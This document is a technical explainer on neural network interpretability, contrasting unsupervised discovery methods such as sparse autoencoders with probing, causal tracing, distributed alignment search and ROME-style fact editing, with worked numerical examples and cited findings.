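# Discovering unknown concepts inside neural networks versus probing for and locating known ones

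## What each kind of method is given and what it returns

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Developers choose a language model's training data and procedure, but training sets a very large number of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers study what those weights compute in two ways. Some start with something they can already name, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France or the concept of deception, and look for where and how the network represents it. Others start with only the network's internal activity, look for regularities in it, and try to name them afterwards. The first approach may miss anything that nobody thought to name, while the second may find regularities that no one can interpret or that have little to do with how the network works.

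### Activations, directions and the residual stream

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation. Researchers treat the activation as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. Every layer then applies two components: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector after layer *n* is simply the starting vector plus every update so far:

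h(n) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(n) + MLP(n)]

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A direction is a vector of length one in such a space. The dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends that way, and researchers interpret this number as the strength of whatever the direction represents. The coordinate axes of the residual stream are not special, because rotating the whole stream, together with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The axes do matter inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. These coordinates are the MLP's neurons, and it makes sense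 to ask what a single neuron responds to.

### Concepts and features

A concept is a property of inputs, or of the model's processing, that someone can state in words, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". A feature is a unit that a method returns, whether a direction, a neuron or an entry in a learned dictionary. A feature may match a concept closely, loosely or not at all.

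Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and the parts of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour) among the things that have been called features, and notes that each choice brings its own assumptions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition, which requires a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect how the model expresses it. Their definition of a concept is looser and allows some that have no natural human description. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to an old distinction in the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation (the part of the system that carries it) and its content (what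 it is about). People use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction inside the model and sometimes meaning what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The distinction between "feature" and "concept" matters a good deal when comparing known and unknown concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) were reluctant to define a feature as a property that humans can understand. They gave the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, which might rely on some chemical structure that nobody at first understands. Defining every feature as a concept would rule out such unexpected features before anyone had looked for them.

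### Concepts as inputs, concepts as outputs

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches, one that identifies "the roles of network components" and one that identifies "network components for given roles". *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction based on each method's inputs and outputs, and argues that sparse autoencoders are suited only to discovery.

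The first kind of method takes a known concept or fact as input. To locate a fact, a researcher supplies prompts that call on it and gets back a place in the network. One way to do this is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. If copying an activation from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" shifts the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries something the answer depends on. To edit a fact, the researcher supplies the fact and its replacement and gets back a changed model. To probe for a concept, the researcher chooses the concept, supplies labelled examples of it, and gets back a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from activations. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) describes two simple ways to turn such labels into a vector: average the activations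 of all the positive examples, or train a linear classifier and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary.

Discovery methods take unlabeled activations and return candidate concepts. For example, the method in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) takes the activations of many tokens at one layer, encodes them, and assigns each to the nearest of *K* learned vectors. It returns *K* groups, each with an average vector and a list of its tokens. These groups are only candidates because the tokens in a group may not share anything a person could state.

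The second kind is useful because networks do not always solve problems as people would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person might carry digits. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and it is hard to imagine anyone building a labelled dataset for it in advance.

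Some methods have features of both kinds. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using truth labels, but someone still has to construct the pairs of opposed statements. In work on circuits, researchers often start with a task they have defined and then find components they did not expect.

### Where human choices enter

An unsupervised method is one that researchers fit without labels for any concept. They still choose the layer, the text they run through the model, the mathematical form of the answer, and which results to look at.

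The sparse autoencoder, currently the best-known discovery method, is a second network trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) fitted such autoencoders to one MLP layer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and a penalty that favours explanations with few active entries. They tried dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 entries and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. They chose that size themselves, since the activations did not determine it, and the penalty reflects their assumption about how networks store information.

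These choices mainly determine the form of the answer, whereas a label determines its content, and this is the main reason for treating the two kinds of method separately. But the choice of data also affects content. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders fitted on a model's general training text usually lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders fitted on chat transcripts had one. Human judgement enters again when people name the directions a method finds. Sharkey and colleagues also describe a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset supplied the example sentences.

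The table sets out the main methods. Principal component analysis, which it includes, finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.

| Method | Given | Returned | Choices before fitting or testing | Choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A fact or task, and contrasting prompts | Places where a swap changes the output | Prompts, components to swap, measure of change | How large an effect counts as a location |
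| Editing | A fact and its replacement | A changed model | Which weights to alter | Which tests count as success or damage |
| Supervised probe | Activations and labels | A classifier | Concept, labels, layer, form of classifier | What accuracy counts as detection |
| Contrast-consistent search | Activations for opposed statements | A direction | How to build the pairs, consistency conditions | Which end of the direction means "true" |
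| Principal components, clustering | Activations | Perpendicular directions, or groups | Text, layer, number of components or groups | Which results to inspect, what to call them |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A dictionary of directions | Text, layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty | Which entries to inspect, what to call them |

Because such choices influence the result, Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition to discover. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This view still allows that some decompositions are bad because they are useless for predicting what the network will do.

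### One plane, two features

A small invented case makes the difference between the methods exact. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that every activation is a point in a plane, and suppose the network uses two directions in it:

u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose u is active when a text is in French and v is active when it is worded like a legal contract. A text with French at strength *a* and contract wording at strength *b* has the activation *a*u + *b*v = (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*). The researcher has labels for French but has never thought about contracts.

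The two directions overlap (u · v = 0.6), so an English contract with *b* = 1 gives a reading of 0.6 along u even though it contains no French.

The researcher now trains a probe for French. If both strengths are always 0 or 1, the French texts lie at (1, 0) and (1.6, 0.8), and the others at (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The linear classifier with the widest margin between the two groups uses the direction (0.8, −0.6). Every French text scores 0.8 on it and every other text scores 0, so the probe separates them perfectly. Its direction is perpendicular to v, rather than equal to u, because the fitting has cancelled out the effect of contract wording, but the researcher has learned nothing about contracts.

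A cruder probe subtracts the average activation of the non-French texts from that of the French ones. If contracts are equally common in both groups, the result is exactly u. If half of the French texts are contracts but only a tenth of the others are, the result is u + 0.4v = (1.24, 0.32), a mixture that the researcher will label "French".

Patching has the same problem. Copying the whole activation from a French contract into a run on ordinary English prose transfers both features, and the researcher will attribute any change in the output to the language. A pair of texts that differ only in language would avoid this, but the researcher would have to know to control for contract wording to build one deliberately. An edit to the weights that acts in proportion to the reading along u will also act on English contracts, at six tenths of its strength.

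Principal component analysis, a discovery method, does badly on the same points. If the two features vary independently and by equal amounts, it returns the directions of u + v and u − v, because it can return only perpendicular directions and the original two are not perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this in the toy-models paper with "cat" and "car", where cat + car and cat − car look like mixtures of features rather than features in their own right.

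A method that explains each activation with as few directions as possible can do better. If French and contract wording seldom occur together, nearly all the non-zero activations lie along one of two rays from the origin, in the directions u and v. The method returns both directions without names. A researcher who reads the texts that activate v may notice that they are contracts. But if most of the French texts were contracts and most of the contracts French, the single direction u + v would account for nearly all the activations, and the method might well return that instead. The method recovers v only when the data fit its sparsity assumption, that few features are active at once.

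### Neurons that respond to several things

Looking at single neurons, the obvious way to find unnamed features, fails even in the plane above. The first neuron has the value 1 for French prose and 0.6 for an English contract, so someone who collected the texts that activate it would find both kinds.

Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and real networks have many. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

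One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks hold more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, as in the English contract, where one active feature makes another appear weakly active. Features that are rarely active rarely interfere, so the extra features may be worth the interference. The plane with u and v is not a case of superposition, since two dimensions have room for two features. Adding a third feature would make it one, because no linear readout could then recover all three strengths in every combination.

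Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how far this applies to real networks.

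A polysemantic neuron also does not prove that superposition is at work. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8. If it fires for two features without distinguishing them, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful, and researchers were still contesting it in 2026.

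This is less of a problem for someone with labels, since a probe can combine all the neurons and needs only one direction that works. Without labels, a researcher has to recover the full set of directions, and principal component analysis cannot return them all if there are more directions than dimensions. That limitation led researchers to use dictionaries with more entries than the layer has neurons.

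## Locating a known fact by intervening on activations

A language model given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" will usually continue with "Seattle". The model computes thousands of activations to produce that answer, and inspecting them does not show which ones the answer depends on. A researcher who already knows the right answer can find out by changing some of the activations and measuring how the model's answer changes.

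### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing. In this method, the researcher supplies a prompt, the correct next word, and the tokens that name the subject, then runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors (the embeddings) of the subject's tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The noise is large, about three times the usual spread of the embeddings, and the model usually loses the answer.
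3. In the restoration run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

If restoring a single activation brings back much of the probability of the right answer, that activation carries information the answer depends on. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, write the tracing effect of the activation v at token *t* and layer *l* as

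tracing effect = p(o | s_noise, r, v(t, l)) − p(o | s_noise, r)

where *o* is the correct answer, s_noise the noised subject and *r* the relation, here "is in the city of". To compare facts that start from different probabilities, they divide by the total amount that the noise took away:

fractional effect = [p(o | s_noise, r, v(t, l)) − p(o | s_noise, r)] / [p(o | s, r) − p(o | s_noise, r)]

The fractional effect is 0 if restoring the activation did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the original probability. In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one, a difference of 0.922. Suppose that restoring one activation raised the corrupted run's probability to a hypothetical 0.400. The tracing effect would be 0.400 − 0.001 = 0.399, and the fractional effect would be 0.399 / 0.922, or about 0.43.

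Meng and colleagues averaged the effect over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, which was a new finding. They also found strong effects at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

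They then restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs only 1.6. When they kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted, restoring the activations in the lowest layers no longer helped. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted did not have this effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject as the model processes its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one such MLP.

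This was an influential answer in 2022 to the question of where a model stores its facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the measurements on the larger GPT-J and found a similar pattern, plus a strong effect from attention in the earliest layers. But these results are averages. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 individual facts in GPT-J, many had their largest effect well outside the layers the averages suggested, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

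A large tracing effect also shows only that information sufficient to recover the answer passes through a place, not that the fact is stored there. Restoring the embeddings of all the subject's tokens would undo the noise and recover the answer completely, but we wouldn't say that the embedding of "Needle" contains the building's location. The case for the MLPs rests on the further experiments that separated them from attention.

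### Matched prompts, and choices that move the answer

Noise this large produces embeddings that never occurred in training. Activation patching between matched prompts, like the earlier ones about the capitals of France and Italy, avoids this by replacing the subject with a similar one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. Matched prompts require more prior knowledge than causal tracing, because the researcher needs a second fact of the same kind, its answer, and a subject with the same number of tokens.

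Zhang and Nanda compared corruption by noise with corruption by matched prompts, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the MLP effects peaked clearly around layer 16. With matched prompts the peak was barely visible, and across their settings it was two to five times lower than with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the matched prompts gave the sharper peak, so they did not conclude that noise always exaggerates the effects.

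They did find signs that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. One of their tests used indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work on the small version of GPT-2 had found attention heads (units within an attention layer) that copy a name to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With a matched prompt that swaps the roles of the names, they attend just as strongly to the other name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct these name-copying heads recovers the answer fully in the matched case but only about halfway in the noised case. A small effect under noise may therefore mean that some other part of the mechanism has broken.

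The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of corruption. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the right answer's lead over a wrong one in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If only two answers are possible, a patch that raises this lead from −6 to −3 raises the right answer's probability from 0.002 to 0.05, while a patch that raises the lead from −1 to 2 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.88. Both patches add three logits, but the first would barely show on a map of probability changes.

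The difference directly affects the 2022 finding. With matched prompts, the effects at the subject's last token totaled 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise and the logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more than the last. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the probability to 0.03, a harmful component can lower it by at most 0.03. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of two known harmful heads in the name task.

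Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer has a small effect. Zhang and Nanda found that windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the window may keep corrupted information out. Either way, the result locates the effect in the window and doesn't show that the middle layer is responsible.

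A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean one is necessary. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still supplies the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one removes the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

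Patching finds components that carry the information that differs between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three main name-copying heads when they changed only the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first mention and the other name. Patching can still find unexpected components, such as the harmful heads, but only among those that respond to the contrast the researcher chose.

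### Distributed alignment search

If the network represents a concept along one direction, a researcher can change only the reading along it instead of copying everything the activation contains. For a base activation *b*, a source activation *s* and a direction *d* of length one, the patched activation is

b + (s · d − b · d) d

In the plane used earlier, French prose has the activation u = (1, 0) and an English contract has v = (0.6, 0.8). Patching the contract along u with the reading from the French prose adds 0.4u and gives (1, 0.8), which is 0.4u + v. The result contains French at only 0.4 of full strength because the two directions overlap, so the English contract already had a reading of 0.6 along u. With a French contract as the source, the same patch would transfer French at full strength. Researchers therefore need to choose the pairs carefully even when they know the right direction.

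The direction is usually unknown, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from the effect of the swap. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher starts by writing a small algorithm as a hypothesis about how the network solves a task. In one of the original tasks, the network receives two pairs of items and must decide whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. A natural hypothesis is that the network first computes whether the items in the first pair are equal and stores the result as an intermediate variable.

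In the base input A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is false. In the source input, the first pair does not match. If the variable took its value from the source input and everything else in the base input stayed the same, neither pair would match and the answer would become true. The algorithm gives this counterfactual answer for any base and source inputs.

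The next step is to search for a part of the activation that behaves like the variable. At a chosen layer, the method applies a learned rotation to the base and source activations, replaces *k* of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. With the network's weights fixed, training adjusts the rotation to maximize how often the network gives the counterfactual answers. The researcher sets *k* in the original version, but a variant called Boundless DAS, described in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), learns it. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the patched network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

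To use DAS, the researcher must specify the variable, its value for every input and its effect on the answer, but not where the variable is or which direction represents it. If the network solves the task in some other way, a low score may show that the hypothesis is wrong, but the search will not produce a better one.

### Can the search create what it finds?

The search optimises for a change in output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can produce the right change by a route the network does not normally use. In its smallest example, a network has three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns *x*. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit disconnected, because it varies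 with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

Patching an input of 1 with an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and converts it into activity in the dormant one.

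A transformer's MLP has plenty of room for such combinations. In the smallest GPT-2, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the name task in an MLP that earlier work had found played little part in it. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, on a scale where 100 per cent leaves no preference on average. Patching the whole MLP gave −8 per cent, which means the preference grew slightly stronger. Patching the single direction that DAS had learned gave 46.7 per cent. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the figure fell to 13.5 per cent.

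They do not reject subspace patching altogether. They used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream between the heads that signal the position of the repeated name and the heads that use that signal. Patching along this direction had an effect of 140.7 per cent, and 127.5 per cent remained after they removed the disconnected part. Earlier work on the circuit had provided other evidence for that location, and they recommend having such evidence before treating a learned direction as part of the model's own computation.

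In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, argue that these cases are ordinary facts about the geometry of activations, which naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore. They also object that the test for an illusion flags good directions. In the three-unit network, they apply it to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and calculate that removing the disconnected part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

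That calculation leaves the remaining vector shortened, but patching along a direction uses a vector of length one. Rescaling the vector to length one makes the output 5 again. Rescaling also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because this tiny network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions here. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not their particular reason, and it is only weak evidence about a real MLP, whose output depends on 768 dimensions.

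Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues give a reason to take shifts too small to change the answer seriously: models often spread a signal over several components, and three components that each removed half of the preference would together reverse the answer.

A later paper, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), offers a simpler check that does not depend on settling what counts as an illusion. It compares every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Copying the whole activation involves no learning, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole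 only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

In the three-unit network, changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4. Patching the sum of the first two units adds 4 to the output, patching their difference subtracts 4, and patching the third unit adds 4. Someone who patched only the sum would miss that the difference cancels the sum's effect whenever the network runs normally.

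Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole activation on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects, so the search favours directions whose effect would be partly cancelled if the rest of the activation were patched too. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Even Makelov and colleagues' successful direction looks somewhat inflated, since patching the entire residual stream at the same place gave a smaller effect, 123.6 per cent. The location may still be correct, but the extra strength is not evidence for it.

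### Alignment without limits

DAS rotates activations, which assumes that the network represents a variable in a linear subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and proves that, under fairly mild conditions, some reversible map will align a network perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same answers.

The two most important conditions are that every input produces a different activation at each layer, and that every possible output is reachable from some activation at each layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the exact input from its activation, assign that input whatever value the algorithm requires, and send each swapped combination to an activation that yields the required answer. Because the map does the computation, this works regardless of how the network itself computes its answers.

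On the name task, Sutter and colleagues trained such non-linear maps to perfect interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In a small network trained on the four-item task, the equality variables had appeared hard to find by the third layer when researchers used rotations. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, so the variables' apparent location depended on the kind of map the researchers allowed.

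They call the result a dilemma because a linear map may miss what a network represents non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find anything. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even if a network and an algorithm agree under corresponding interventions, this may not show where the network represents each variable.

One reply is to require that the map work on new cases, since the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map had low accuracy. This test is useful, but it is an incomplete defence because the maps did generalise to new sentences that used names seen in training.

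Another reply is to keep the map linear. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds some empirical support, reporting that as of August 2025 no large pretrained language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks.

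*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also mislead, because some combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the hypothesised variable. In one test, a linear map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

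DAS can fail to find a variable when its map is restricted and it is tested on new cases. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in column addition, a variable familiar from school arithmetic. The researchers trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs of problems for each of two versions of a model, then tested it on 64 new pairs. The swap succeeded on 1.6 per cent of them in one version and 12.5 per cent in the other. The models may not represent a carry, or they may represent it in a form or place that the search did not cover.

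## Editing a known fact, and what an edit shows about where it is stored

If a model stores a fact in a particular place, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this. Causal tracing had pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers, so they rewrote facts by altering one of those MLPs, and took their success as confirmation that the facts were stored there. However, later experiments suggest that the edits would have worked in many other places too.

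### A weight matrix as a store of keys and values

An MLP multiplies its neuron activations by a matrix, W, to produce the vector it adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Space Needle". The value is W times the key, and on this view it contains properties of the subject, such as its location.

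To edit the fact, the researcher chooses a new value and looks for the matrix that returns it for the subject's key while changing the values of other keys as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. The problem has an exact solution:

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the original matrix and W' the edited one.
- k is the subject's key and v is the new value.
- v − Wk is the gap between the value the researcher wants and the one the matrix now returns.
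- C is the sum of qqᵀ over a large sample of keys q, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. It records which directions the model's keys usually occupy.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, which means that all its outputs lie along a single direction.

For any key q, the edit therefore adds some multiple of the same vector:

W'q = Wq + (v − Wk) × [(C⁻¹k)ᵀq / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

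When q is the subject's own key, the fraction is 1 and the output is exactly v. For any other key, the fraction measures how much the edit also affects that key's output.

The subject's key varies a little with the preceding text, so Meng and colleagues averaged it over 50 short random openings. They found the new value, v, by optimizing the MLP's output at the subject's last token until the model predicted the new answer. A penalty discouraged changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the edit would not change what kind of thing the subject was. The new value is therefore whatever vector leads the later layers to produce the desired answer, and the procedure does not require it to resemble the way the model normally represents a location.

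### A worked edit

Take a plane again, and let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every key returns itself. The subject's key is k = (1, 0) and the new value is v = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so the edited matrix is

W' = I + (−1, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)

The subject's key now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it, still returns (0, 1). But a third key, (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4) instead of itself. It overlaps with the subject's key by 0.6, so it receives six tenths of the change. If this third key belonged to another Seattle landmark, the edit would have moved that landmark part of the way to the new city.

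The matrix C is meant to limit this leakage. Suppose the sample text contains only the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), equally often. C then has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), C⁻¹k becomes (1, −0.75), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The subject's key still returns (0, 1), but (0.6, 0.8) now returns itself. The edit has stopped responding to the second key, just as the French probe stopped responding to contract wording, and it uses the same direction. But (0, 1), which did not appear in the sample, now returns (0.75, 0.25) instead of itself. In two dimensions, the edit can protect only one other direction. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, but far more subjects to protect than neurons, so some leakage is unavoidable.

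### One fact, then thousands

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they compiled of 21,919 false statements meant to be difficult to insert. An edit counted as effective if it made the new answer more probable than the old one. They applied the same test to paraphrases of the prompt, and checked that the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100 per cent on the edited prompts, 96.4 on paraphrases and 75.4 on the similar subjects, for which the unedited model scored 78.1. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100 per cent on the edited prompts, but only 40.4 on the similar subjects.

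The effects went beyond the wording of the edit. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. As before the edit, it wrongly described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer.

They then repeated the edits at every combination of layer and token. The edits generalized best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where the effects in causal tracing were strongest. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

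*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once. It spreads the change over several layers and can handle about a hundred times more edits than earlier methods. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT minimizes the combined squared error on old and new keys. A single solution can therefore cover a whole batch of facts, and the matrix doesn't have to fit any of them perfectly. In the first worked edit, giving old and new keys equal weight would make the subject's key return (0.5, 0.5), halfway between its old and new values.

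### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

The agreement between tracing and editing in the ROME experiments was an agreement between averages. Hase and colleagues tested whether it held for individual facts. The 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J came from CounterFact, and the model already completed all of them correctly. For each one they ran ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

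rewrite score = [p_after(new) − p_before(new)] / [1 − p_before(new)]

If editing works by replacing a stored fact, edits should do better where the fractional tracing effect at the edited layer is large. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

In regressions across all the layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together explained 94.8 per cent. Someone choosing where to edit would therefore gain almost nothing from tracing the fact first. The result was similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where the location ought to matter most.

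These figures are hard to interpret because nearly all the edits succeeded. The average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. Scores at layer 6 can't have varied much, so there was little for tracing to predict, and most of the variation explained by the choice of layer must come from the failures at the last layer. The scores for paraphrases are a better test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of their variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3 per cent. The high success rate is also a problem for the original inference, because if edits work at almost every layer, a successful edit at one of them can't show that the fact was stored there.

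Inserting a falsehood is a different task from restoring a true answer, which is what causal tracing does. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four variants of the editing problem to bring the two closer together. Take the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The original problem, which they call Error Injection, is to make the model answer "Sweden". The variants are:

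- Tracing Reversal, which changes the answer to whatever the model said when noise corrupted the subject.
- Fact Erasure, which lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification, which raises the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Forcing, which raises the probability of "Spain" when the subject is corrupted by noise.

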